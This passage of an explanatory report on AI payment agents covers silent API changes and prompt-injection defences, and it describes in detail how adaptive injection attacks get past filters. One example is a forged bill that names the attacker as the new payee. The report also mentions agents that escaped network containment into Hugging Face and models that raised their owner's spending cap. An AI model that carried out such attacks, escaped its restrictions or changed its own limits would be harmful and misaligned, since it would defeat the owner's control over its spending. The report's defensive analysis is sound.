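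| Wrong value, no error | 374 | 58.8% |
| Nothing wrong | 306 | 26.8% |

Across the three loud faults, agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials. The type of error made almost no difference, although a timeout needs only a retry and a missing tool needs a new plan. Agents missed wrong values much more often, which is consistent with the gap between loud and silent faults in Mazumder and Lia's AgentCheck tests.

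The last row of the table is the baseline. A separate model scored each trial by reading the tool call, the result and what the agent wrote next, without knowing whether there had been a fault. It judged that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had worked. These were false alarms by either the agent or the scoring model, which agreed with a human on 86% of the trials that both scored. The baseline excludes fault-free trials in which a simulated service returned an error of its own, such as a failed login, because agents are right to report those errors.

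If false alarms are just as common when a value is wrong, some of the 58.8% were luck, and agents really caught (58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8), or about 44%, of the wrong values. The same calculation gives about 88% for explicit errors.

Some realistic changes are about as hard to spot as Kraishan's. A switch from dollars per kilo to dollars per pound lowers a price by 55%, which is within the range of the altered numbers. The switch from dollars to cents multiplies the price by 100, which is easier to notice, but only for an agent with some idea of what the price should be.

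In 480 of the trials, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction made no real difference. The models detected 59.6% of wrong values with it and 60.6% without it.

An earlier study by Sun and colleagues found that a short warning did help, but their models judged a single result on request. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction may be less effective when the agent has to notice a problem in the middle of a longer task. Another possible reason is that the agents had no expectations to compare the result with. If the café owner's agent learns the price of coffee data from the service that has changed, it has nothing to check the price against. The test covered one instruction and two models, so a more specific instruction, such as "data never costs more than $5", might work better.

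Using a reasoning model did not help either. Across the three pairs, the reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts. They changed their next action more often but were about equally likely to recover. The difference in noticing was clearest in the Qwen pair. Three pairs are too few to show that reasoning models are generally worse at noticing faults.

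Wrong values seemed to have little effect on the changes agents made to the simulated service, such as new bookings. Trials with a wrong value ended in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs of the same task matched 63.3% of the time. This comparison doesn't count cases where an agent only repeats a wrong value to the user. A payment agent is at greater risk, because the price it reads often becomes the amount it sends.

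Loud failures can cost money too. After a timeout, agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of trials, but with identical inputs in only 1.1%. Some of these calls were probably legitimate, but software that blocks only exact duplicates would have let nearly all of them through. This is another reason to tie a payment's request key to the purchase rather than to the individual tool call.

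The models in this experiment, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the best models of late 2026. Newer models may catch more wrong values.

### Renamed fields and look-alike tools

Sometimes the names, descriptions or list of an agent's tools change while what the tools do stays the same. This is called interface drift. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) measures the damage it causes and tests a way to repair it.

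Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used 300 examples from DICE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out the right tool call from a conversation among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley leaderboard. They rewrote tool descriptions to include outdated examples or advertising language, renamed and reordered input fields, and added tools that resembled the right one. The changes to the Berkeley examples were harsher, with three added tools instead of one.

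The repair works like this:

1. The model produces a tool call from the changed list of tools.
2. Ordinary code compares the call with the current definition of the chosen tool and looks for missing or invalid fields.
3. If the model left out the tool's name, the software asks it to choose one from the current list.
4. If the call is invalid, the software shows the model the errors and a standard description of the tool, and asks for one corrected call.

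The repair runs only on invalid calls, so it ran on just 16% of the DICE examples and 32% of the Berkeley ones. The table gives the share of correct calls.

| Benchmark | Original tools | After drift | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE (300 examples) | 76.3% | 71.7% | 81.3% |
| Berkeley (200 examples) | At most 80.5% | 58.0% | 80.5% |

The 76.3% comes from a separate run on the same examples. The original Berkeley score was at most 161 out of 200, because the model got 116 calls right after the drift, and the drift had broken 45 that were right before.

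The repair fixed 19 of the 22 DICE calls and 33 of the 45 Berkeley calls that the drift had broken, and it broke none that still worked. It also corrected some mistakes the model had made with the original tools, which is why the DICE score ended up higher than before the drift.

In a separate comparison on the Berkeley examples, repeating the request raised accuracy by only 2 points. Telling the model that its call was invalid and listing the available tools raised it by 3.5 points, and the full repair raised it by 20.5. The larger gain evidently depended on telling the model what was wrong with its call.

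On DICE, adding one look-alike tool lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on its own, compared with 1.3 for rewriting descriptions and 0.7 for altering fields. The café owner's agent could face the same problem if her bank added a "request payment" tool beside "send payment".

But each DICE example originally had only one tool, so the model could not choose the wrong one until the researchers added another. Real agents often have many tools already. *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling* (Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor, 2025) mentions a coding agent with about 1,200. Adding one more to such a list could have quite a different effect.

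The repair did well largely because the drift produced calls that software could recognise as wrong. The checking code flagged 20 of the 22 broken DICE calls and all 45 broken Berkeley calls. But it can't flag a valid call with the wrong contents. A request to pay 4 matches the definition of "amount" both before and after the switch to cents, so the repair would never start.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues point out that repair can also help an attacker. If someone adds a malicious tool to the list and the model calls it incorrectly, the software will help the model correct the call. They advise checking where new tools come from.

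The results may look different with stronger models. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, itself an old model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on the Berkeley examples. The repair is also less reliable with some models. With Llama-4-Scout, it fixed only 1 of the 11 calls that the drift had broken, because the model often failed to name a tool.

The researchers also invented the changes. They compared these with 11 real changelog entries from Stripe and Notion, a maker of note-taking software, and found direct counterparts for six and close ones for three. The changes are therefore fairly realistic, but the comparison is too small to show how common each kind is.

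### Repairs that pass the usual tests

When an outside change breaks a program, its developer can ask a model to repair the code and then test the repair before using it. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many wrong repairs pass such tests.

They used 60 documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript programs) and the database software SQLite. Some cause an error, and others silently alter a result. In one, Python's function for adding up numbers became more accurate, so its totals no longer matched those already stored in a ledger.

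For each task, the researchers started with a program that worked on the old version and used the documentation to list possible replacement code. Because the list was finite, they could run every possible repair built from it. They used hidden tests to decide which repairs were correct, then counted how many of the wrong ones passed a smaller set of visible tests, like those a developer might run.

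Tests on typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, taken from the release notes describing the change, cut this to 6.5%. The tests rejected only 1% of correct repairs in both cases. Because the researchers had first seen this effect in an earlier study, they also looked separately at 15 changes they had added since, and the share of wrong repairs let through fell from 47.1% to 6.1%.

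Typical inputs make poor tests because they often give the same result before and after a change. Suppose a payment company starts charging a fee on payments above $50. A test payment of $4 gives the same result as before, but a payment of $60 reveals the fee. In 18 of the 52 tasks behind the main result, even the unrepaired program passed the typical tests on the new version, so those tests could not show that it needed repair or whether a repair was right. The fall from 41.0% to 6.5% is therefore an estimate of the gap a developer leaves by testing only the cases that normally come up.

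One objection is that the researchers wrote both the unusual inputs and the hidden tests, and kept an unusual input only if the old program failed on it. To address this, they had GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap OpenAI model, write inputs from the release notes and the program's requirements, without seeing the program or the hidden tests. With up to three of these inputs per task, 7.0% of the wrong repairs got through, almost as few as with the researchers' own input.

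The researchers asked the model to mark which of its own inputs the old result no longer applied to. When they left out the marked inputs, the share of wrong repairs that got through rose from 7.0% to 15.7%, because the model tended to mark the inputs that exposed the change.

The 41.0% depends on which wrong repairs are among the options, so it is not a general failure rate. With more options, the share fell from 27.8% to 4.5%. The researchers then added 233 pieces of code that matched the old results on typical inputs, most of which led to wrong programs. On average across tasks, the unusual input failed to catch 16.8% of these harder wrong programs.

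Many of the wrong programs that passed had a limit slightly wrong or handled only part of the affected range. In the fee example, a repair that applied the fee only above $55 would pass a test at $60 and fail one at $52. Testing several inputs from the affected range therefore catches more wrong programs than testing one. Of the 297 harder wrong programs, 31 passed the researchers' input, but only 10 also passed the inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna.

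In a final stage, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing from a menu. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the unusual input cut the share of wrong programs that passed, from 51.7% to 11.4%. For GPT-5.6-luna, it cut the share only from 71.3% to 48.1%. The estimate for GPT-5.6-luna is rough, because that model wrote only 23 wrong programs that ran without errors on the typical input. It suggests that a better model may make fewer mistakes, but that the remaining ones may be harder to find.

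Chen and colleagues' method would be harder to use on web APIs, and they make no claim about them. They obtained the correct answers by running the old program on the old version of the software. A payment company can switch off its old version for everyone, so a developer would need to have saved that version's answers beforehand. If the company doesn't announce the change, the developer also has no release notes to take an input from.

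### Real changes at exchanges

There appears to be no documented case of a trading or payment agent losing money because an exchange, bank or payment company changed its API, so the evidence for this risk is experimental. The nearest published losses have other causes. Liu's *Two Losses, Two Systemic Bugs*, for example, describes an automated trading system that opened a position twice the intended size and lost $6.63 because of a bug in the system itself.

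The absence of reported cases is only weak evidence that such losses are rare. An owner can easily mistake a silent error for a bad trade or a supplier's mistake, and a company that finds the real cause has little reason to publish it.

Such changes are fairly common. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, has been moving its prices from whole cents to dollars. In its example, the same price appears as 12 in the old field and as "0.1200" in a new field called "price_dollars". Adding a field with a new name is safer than changing the unit in the old one, because old programs can keep reading the old field.

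Another of the exchange's interfaces uses one price field for both units, and the program selects the unit with a setting it sends at login. In cents mode, Kalshi drops fractions of a cent, so an order at 50.5 cents becomes one at 50 cents. Field names do not always show the unit either. As of November 2026, Kalshi warns developers that the ending "_fp" appears on both contract quantities and some dollar amounts.

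Two other changes could easily cause a program to miscalculate profits. According to Kalshi, the old cents fields round down, so a payout of 0.81 cents per contract appears as 0. A program that multiplied that figure by 10,000 contracts would record $0 instead of $81. In February 2026, Kalshi also began reporting real settlement fees in a field that had always contained zero. A program that subtracted both this field and its own fee estimate would have been correct before the change but would now subtract the fee twice.

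Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced that it would remove one of its withdrawal commands on 30 November 2026. Before then, as withdrawals moved to a new system, the old command would return an ID of all zeros. A program that used the ID to tell withdrawals apart could mistake a second withdrawal for a copy of the first.

### Version pinning, contract tests and unknown fields

Version pinning means using a fixed version of an API, so that changes arrive only when the program's owner moves to a newer one. It worked as intended in an update that Interactive Brokers, an American broker, announced for February 2026. The update changed some trade sizes from whole numbers to decimals, but only for programs using version 10.44 or later.

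Pinning a version usually only delays a change. In August 2025 the software company monday.com gave six months' notice that it would deprecate two API versions (*Deprecating versions 2025-01 and 2024-10 on February 15th, 2026*, 2025). An owner who ignores such notices may have to deal with changes from several versions at once.

Pinning a version also fixes only what the company treats as part of it. *Tool Behavior Drift* (Pan, 2026) quotes an engineer's example of a service that returns a list in the usual format but sometimes leaves out the newest records. An agent that checks a list of past payments before paying could miss one it made seconds earlier and pay again. An old field can also become misleading without changing, as Kalshi's cents fields did once payouts could be smaller than a cent.

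A contract test sends an outside service a known request and checks that the answer still has the meaning the program was written to handle. To catch the silent switch to cents, the café owner's software could send $4 from one of her accounts to another every morning and check that the first account's balance fell by exactly $4.00.

Contract tests can also compare a tool's description with what the tool returns. Pan (2026) gives the example of a tool whose description still mentions a user ID after the service has started returning an account ID. The model may then output a made-up user ID because the description mentions one.

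But contract tests check only the cases someone thought to include, which is the weakness Chen and colleagues measured. The $4 test would miss a new fee on payments above $50. A test that runs each morning would also miss a change made at noon, leaving the rest of that day's payments exposed.

Many developers also test against a simulated copy of a service, which may be less strict than the real one. In an earlier part of their project, Chen and colleagues tried six tasks with simulated web services. Three repairs passed the visible check but failed a fuller one. In all three, the program reused an old access token when it should have logged in again, and the simulated service accepted the token.

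The agent's software can also refuse to pay when a reply contains an unexpected field or lacks an expected one. In July 2026, for example, Kalshi removed a field called "response_price_units", which, judging by its name, gave the unit of the prices. A program that relied on this field should stop when it is missing rather than guess the unit.

This rule misses any change that keeps the old names and format, including the silent switch to cents, Kalshi's fee field and Kraken's row of zeros. It also makes the agent stop trading over harmless additions, such as the new "price_dollars" field, which did not affect programs that read the old one.

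An owner whose agent keeps halting for such reasons may turn the rule off. To reduce the interruptions, she could apply it only to replies from the payment company, but then it would miss changes like the one to a supplier's price list that led to the $400 payment in the earlier example.

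## Defences that stop known attacks and miss new ones

Filters against prompt injection have the same kind of gap as the missing-field rule. Developers mostly build and test them with existing attacks, so a good score shows that a filter recognises those attacks, but a thief can write a different one. An adaptive attack is one rewritten to get past a particular defence, and recent experiments show how much difference the rewriting makes.

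### AgentDojo's simulated bank

Most of this research builds on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that use email, workplace chat, travel sites and a bank. The banking part has 11 tools and 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file. It also has nine attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every goal gives 144 test cases.

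In each test, AgentDojo hides an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a bill. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the attack succeeded. This is safer than asking a model to judge, because the model might fall for the same injection. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to check that the agent can carry it out.

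AgentDojo's standard attack is a message that pretends to come from the account holder and tells the model to do the attacker's task first. Its wording hardly changes from case to case. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that defending against any one attack is very easy, and they designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks. Many researchers used the one that came with it instead. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on prompt injection attacks used automated search to write the attacks, while tests of defences still relied mainly on handwritten templates.

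### How AutoDojo writes new attacks

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, added an attacker that learns from its results:

1. The software tries several existing attacks on the defended agent and counts how often each one succeeds.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the ranking and guesses why some attacks did better and what kind of defence the agent has.
3. The model writes one new injection, usually by changing or combining the most successful ones.
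4. The software plants the new text where agents with different requests will read it, and counts the successes.
5. After six rounds of steps 2 to 4, the software keeps the best new text.

The attacker does not see inside the agent or know which defence is running. It is realistic to let the attacker count successful attacks, because a thief can see how many payments arrive.

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences of three kinds:

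- Two change the prompt. Reminder puts a warning before everything a tool returns. Spotlighting puts markers around it and tells the model not to follow instructions between them.
- Four filter what the agent reads. PromptGuard, PIGuard and ProtectAI are small models that score each sentence, and the software deletes the suspicious ones. DataFilter is a larger model that rewrites the text without the injected instructions.
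- Four restrict what the agent can do. Progent and DRIFT work out from the owner's request which actions to allow. CaMeL and ROPE track where the details of an action came from, so they can block a payment if the recipient's account number came from a stranger's document.

The table shows the share of the 144 banking cases in which the attacker succeeded, first with AgentDojo's fixed attack and then with AutoDojo's generated attacks.

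| Defence | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% → 67.4% | 6.9% → 10.4% | 12.5% → 13.2% |
| Reminder | 50.7% → 54.2% | 1.4% → 1.4% | 1.4% → 4.2% |
| Spotlighting | 61.8% → 56.9% | 5.6% → 3.5% | 9.7% → 9.7% |
| PromptGuard | 63.9% → 61.1% | 2.1% → 2.8% | 11.1% → 12.5% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 56.3% | 0% → 6.3% | 0% → 9.0% |
| ProtectAI | 5.6% → 22.2% | 1.4% → 2.8% | 3.5% → 9.0% |
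| DataFilter | 22.2% → 40.3% | 0% → 4.9% | 0.7% → 12.5% |
| Progent | 8.3% → 10.4% | 2.8% → 2.1% | 2.8% → 6.9% |
| DRIFT | 4.9% → 10.4% | 0.7% → 0.7% | 0.7% → 2.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| ROPE | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

PIGuard's score against the fixed attack is the most misleading. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped that attack in all 144 cases, but the generated attacks succeeded in 81. They succeeded in 97 with no defence, so PIGuard made only a modest difference against them.

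In a few cells, the generated attacks did worse than the fixed one. AutoDojo has to return new text even when an old attack works better, but a real attacker would use the more effective one. The higher of the two figures is therefore the better guide to the risk.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of filter. Generated attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4-mini with no defence than against GPT-4o-mini with any of the four filters. The fixed attack never succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, also undefended, and the generated ones did in 3 of the 144 cases. But with PIGuard, the attack success rate against DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable model in the study, went from 0% to 13.2% on the banking cases.

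CaMeL and ROPE blocked every banking attack because they restrict what the agent can do and do not need to recognise an attack. But such restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its job. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 93.8% of the banking tasks with no attack and no defence, 81.2% with ROPE and 37.5% with CaMeL. In a separate set of 20 shopping tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed seven without a defence and none with Progent.

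Filters can also stop agents from completing their tasks. With PIGuard, the share of tasks that GPT-4o-mini completed across banking, chat and travel fell from 66.7% to 43.9%, because the filter deleted harmless text that the agent needed. The number of banking tasks the model completed did not fall.

Ma and colleagues ran each test only once and advise against drawing conclusions from small differences, but the increase from 0% to 56.3% is large.

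### A bill with a new payee

In one of the banking cases, an attack gets past PIGuard when the customer asks the agent to pay the December bill, which is in a file the attacker can edit.

In the fixed attack, the file contains a message to the AI assistant, supposedly from the customer, telling it to make a different payment first. PIGuard deletes nearly all of this, so the agent receives a harmless fragment and has nothing to pay.

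AutoDojo's version looks like a bill. It lists a small fee, names the attacker's account as the payee and mentions that the payment details have changed. None of its sentences reads as a command to an AI, so PIGuard leaves the document unchanged. The agent pays the attacker and tells the customer it has settled the bill.

The payment was for only 0.01 because the attacker wanted the payment reference to include a personal detail from the customer's past transactions. A spending cap would not have blocked such a small payment.

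A better filter that judges wording could not reliably solve this problem. Suppose the café owner's coffee supplier changes banks and sends a bill with a new account number. A thief could copy that bill and replace only the number. Nothing in either bill would show which account belongs to the supplier, so the filter would have to pass both or block both. If it blocked both, the café owner couldn't pay the supplier's real bill.

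She needs information from somewhere else to tell the bills apart, such as the account she paid last month or a call to the supplier on a number she already had. A program could make the first check by comparing payees, without needing to look for suspicious language.

The risk also depends on how much of a task the user leaves to outside documents. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks on this basis and tested them with PIGuard and GPT-4o-mini. Generated attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, and in 31.1% when the user had named the action but left details such as the amount or payee to a document. They succeeded in 54.2% when the user left even the choice of action to a document, though that figure comes from only 24 cases.

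Eleven of the 16 banking tasks are of the middle kind, and so is almost any purchase through x402, where the seller supplies the price and the recipient. Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmarks neglect tasks in which an agent has to act on what it reads. This makes defences that keep outside information away from the agent look more effective than they are.

### Attackers with more time and money

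AutoDojo's attacker has fairly modest resources. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a much better-equipped team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some were defences against prompt injection and some against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

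Spotlighting and a method that repeats the user's request after each tool result let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the attacks found by an automated search. For a model specially trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. The searched attacks also got past ProtectAI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71% of the time.

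The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario they tried. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all. One attack that got past ProtectAI looked like a routine note about company policy. Nasr and colleagues say a detector could not flag such notes without also blocking many more that are harmless.

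These rates show what is possible with a lot of effort, not how often real attacks will succeed. The automated search had plenty of computing power and access to the filters' confidence scores, which a thief usually can't get. None of the 12 defences restricts an agent's actions the way CaMeL and ROPE do.

But an attacker may not need the extra resources. Across the three sets of AgentDojo tasks, AutoDojo's success rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini was 26.0% after two rounds, 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. Showing the attacking model PIGuard's scores and the reasons for each failure lowered the rate to 23.4%, because the model then optimised its text for getting past the filter and made it less persuasive to the agent.

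### How much newer models have improved

AI companies now publish injection tests in the system cards for new models. The tests differ too much to rank the models, but they show real progress.

VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

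In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Simula, a Norwegian research institute, says in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the same card, despite its reassuring headline, shows Mythos 5 and its safeguards becoming less effective at blocking injections. Both findings could be right, since a model can improve on one test and get worse on another.

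In OpenAI's results, GPT-5.6 resisted known attacks better than harder ones. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that the Sol version scored a perfect 1.000 on known attacks through connectors, which link the model to services such as email. Agents make payments through tool calls, and on a harder set of attacks involving search and tool calls, Sol scored 0.910, so roughly one in eleven got through.

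OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes the model as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. The November card for GPT-6.2 is harder to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying it found regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the models in response. Jailbreaks are different from prompt injections, so this does not show whether the models' resistance to injections improved or worsened. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, so its test results may be a poorer guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

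### What a low failure rate means over many attempts

A defence that stops 99% of attacks sounds safe, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt is independent, the chance of stopping 100 in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

If a defence stops 99% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. To keep that chance below 1% over 100 attempts, a defence would have to stop about 99.99% of them.

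Real attempts are not independent, as the Opus 4.6 figures show. If each attempt had a separate 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would have a 79% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. In Anthropic's test, reaching 79% took about 200 attempts. Evidently, some situations withstand many attempts while others fail after a few. The formula can therefore overstate the risk to one agent from an attacker who repeats similar attempts. Dependence also exposes owners to risk as a group, because a text that works against one agent will probably work against others with the same model and filter.

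If a defence instead passes all of about 300 independent tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 1%. The same calculation gave the café owner 299 runs to catch a one-in-a-hundred mistake. For n tests, the bound is the failure rate p at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing no failures, falls to 5%. This bound is approximately 3/n. By the exact formula, GPT-6 Astra's success on the 26 adversarial payment tasks in the Agent Money Benchmark is consistent with a failure rate of up to 11%.

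The bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same source as the tests. None of the 144 fixed banking attacks succeeded against PIGuard, which gives an upper bound of about 2% on their success rate if they are treated as independent. That assumption is generous, because the attacks were copies of much the same message. The generated attacks succeeded 56.3% of the time, or 27 times the bound. Running the fixed attack another 10,000 times would have made the bound much tighter without making the filter any less vulnerable to the generated attacks.

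### Causes that are not on the list

The same problem affects other kinds of safeguards. Testers list possible failures and score a safeguard by the share it handles. The score doesn't measure whether the safeguard can handle failures missing from the list. Tests with typical inputs missed many bad repairs after software changes for this reason, and OpenClaw's designers had not planned for the kind of crash that kept Lobstar's memory flush from running.

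Success against known attacks can carry over to new ones to some extent. Researchers publish new attacks, developers train models on them, and the next version can do better. GPT-5.4-mini resisted the generated attacks far better than GPT-4o-mini did, although AutoDojo wrote new ones for each model. Whatever OpenAI changed between the two, the newer model had learned more than a set of old phrases. But success hardly carried over at all for PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, and the score on the fixed attack did not reveal whether it would.

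Testing defences on more tasks can also reveal weaknesses. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used AgentDojo's bank to test whether agents would email a customer's personal data to a stranger. On the original 16 tasks, some defences cut the attack success rate to zero. On an extended set of 48 tasks, none of AgentDojo's built-in defences prevented every leak.

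Adding known attacks to a defence helps less when the attacker adapts to it. Ma and colleagues accept that a developer could improve PIGuard by training it on AutoDojo's attacks. An attacker could then run the same six rounds against the improved filter. The developer has to release a defence before anyone can attack it, so the attacker can always adapt to the latest version.

Most real attacks are probably crude, and Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated ones. But the web count by Khodayari and colleagues can't confirm that most are crude, because their search for stock phrases would miss subtler attacks. Crude attacks may also become less common as models improve, because criminals have little reason to keep using a text that no longer earns money. Anyone who can set up a fake software library can also run six rounds with a rented model.

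The reply is more convincing for accidents. A payment company doesn't study the café owner's tests before choosing which field to change, so if her tests cover the most common changes, they will probably catch most accidents. A thief looks for whatever the tests leave out. A filter's score is therefore a better guide to how many copied attacks it will stop than to how much money she could lose to a new one. A filter is still worth having if it doesn't interfere with the agent's work, but a score of 144 out of 144 doesn't justify putting more money in the agent's wallet.

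## Spending rules enforced outside the model

Unlike a filter, a spending cap does not have to recognise an attack to stop it. If the café owner's wallet has a limit of $20 a day, it rejects a $400 payment whether the agent is following a thief's instructions, misreading its balance or mistaking cents for dollars.

### The model as an untrusted part

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. The operating system checks a program's request to open a file before allowing it. Similarly, separate software called a reference monitor checks each payment the model proposes against a fixed policy, then permits or rejects it. The researchers intend this check to work whatever the cause of a bad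 proposal, so it should cover the model's own errors as well as attacks.

This works only if every action passes through the monitor and the agent can't tamper with the monitor. The first condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose the café owner caps her agent's wallet at $20 a day but also lets the agent use her browser, where a shop has saved her card. The agent can then spend on the card, which the cap doesn't cover.

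One objection is that a capable enough model will find a way around any monitor. The researchers discuss the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents got out through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could contact the internet on their behalf. The researchers conclude that OpenAI had applied the principles incompletely, and that the incident does not show that containment is hopeless. This reading is fair but hard to refute, because one can describe any escape afterwards as a route that somebody forgot to close. Payments are probably easier to contain than general computing, since money can usually leave an account in only a few ways.

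The researchers also concede that an enforced policy may not capture what the owner wants. Given the instruction "spend no more than $5 on useful coffee data", code can easily check the $5 limit, but it has no simple test for whether the data is useful.

### Refusing by default

Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists eight principles for designing such controls. One is to refuse by default: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." An allowlist follows this principle because it permits only the recipients or actions it names, whereas a blocklist permits any it doesn't name.

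By their argument, a faulty allowlist tends to refuse payments it should allow, which the owner soon notices, while a faulty blocklist tends to allow payments it should refuse, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Bankr's block on Grok was a blocklist with one entry, and nobody noticed it was missing until the theft. If Bankr had instead kept an allowlist of accounts whose posts could move money, losing the list would have stopped every customer's payments from X, and customers would have complained at once.

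Another of the principles, least privilege, is to give each program only the access its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. They also point out that it is hard to prove a system prevents all unauthorised use, because the designer would have to show that he had anticipated every possible threat. A designer can limit losses without anticipating every threat.

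### Five controls and where they run

| Control | What it checks | Where it should run | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The amount, per payment or per day | Bank, card issuer or wallet company | Any payment below the cap |
| Allowlist | The recipient | Bank, card issuer or wallet company | A wrong amount or a bad purchase from a permitted seller |
| Delay | How long the order has been waiting | Bank or wallet company | Any payment that nobody reviews in time |
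| Human approval | Whatever the person notices | A device the agent cannot operate | Any payment the person wrongly approves |
| Separate low-balance account | Whether the account holds enough money | Bank or blockchain | Anything up to the balance |

An allowlist works well for an agent that pays the same few suppliers. It would have stopped the AutoDojo bill that named a new payee. If the real coffee supplier changes banks, the café owner has to add the new account herself, which gives her a reason to call the supplier first. But an allowlist is of little use to an agent that compares unfamiliar data sellers or, like Lobstar, gives money to strangers.

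A delay has to come before the wallet signs, because a settled x402 payment is final. Waiting a day for every purchase would make the agent useless for urgent ones, so the café owner might delay only payments above $50 or the first payment to a new recipient. She also needs a message when a payment is waiting, because a delay she doesn't know about would only postpone the loss.

The separate account is the simplest control, because nobody has to write code that interprets payments correctly. It also limits the loss if a thief steals the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet and bypasses the wallet company's cap. Automatic top-ups remove that limit, because an account that holds $50 but refills from the café owner's savings puts those savings at risk.

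Owners also have to switch on any optional controls, and nobody was there to do this for Grok's Bankr wallet. The agent must not be able to change these controls. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) found in *I-HITL* that most of the models they tested raised their owner's spending cap at least once. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege applies here, because a single accident or deception does not open a lock that needs two separately held keys.

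### The most an owner can lose

Let B be the balance the agent can reach, C the daily cap, and D the number of days until someone notices a problem and stops the agent. Then

loss ≤ min(B, C × D).

If an agent has a balance of $10,000 and a daily spending cap of $200, and a problem takes seven days to detect, the loss is at most $1,400. Without the cap, the agent could lose all $10,000 in a minute.

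| Days until detection | Most the owner can lose |
|---|---|
| 1 | $200 |
| 7 | $1,400 |
| 30 | $6,000 |
| 50 or more | $10,000 |

The formula does not include the size of each payment. Forty $5 payments a day come to $200, so the cap allows 280 of them in a week. A seller who sizes payments to pass under limits, as Zscaler suspects the fake licence site does, can take as much as one who asks for $200 at a time. Adding a limit of $5 per payment would not change the total, but limiting the number of payments as well would. With three payments a day of at most $5 each, the week's loss could not exceed $105.

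Halving the time until detection helps as much as halving the cap. The café owner can easily do both. She spends $5 a month on data, so she has no reason to allow $200 a day, and she can check payments every evening instead of once a week. She should check them in the bank's or blockchain's records, not in the agent's own report.

The possible loss also depends slightly on how the cap defines a day. If the cap resets at midnight, a theft that runs from noon on Monday to noon the following Monday spans eight calendar days, so the loss could reach $1,600. A cap on spending in any 24-hour period avoids this.

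The bound holds only if the cap counts every way of losing money and nobody raises it or refills the account. If two agents share the account and each has its own $200 daily cap, their combined limit is $400 a day.

### What a cap may not count

Many cryptocurrencies let the owner of a wallet give someone else permission to withdraw money from it. An exchange program might ask for this permission to collect the tokens it is about to trade. Granting permission moves no money, so a cap that adds up transfers records $0. The other party can then withdraw the money directly on the blockchain, possibly months later, without going through the company that enforces the cap. A safer cap counts the whole permitted amount as spent on the day the agent grants permission, and rejects permissions that have no limit. Card spending caps face a similar problem when a free trial becomes a $50 monthly subscription.

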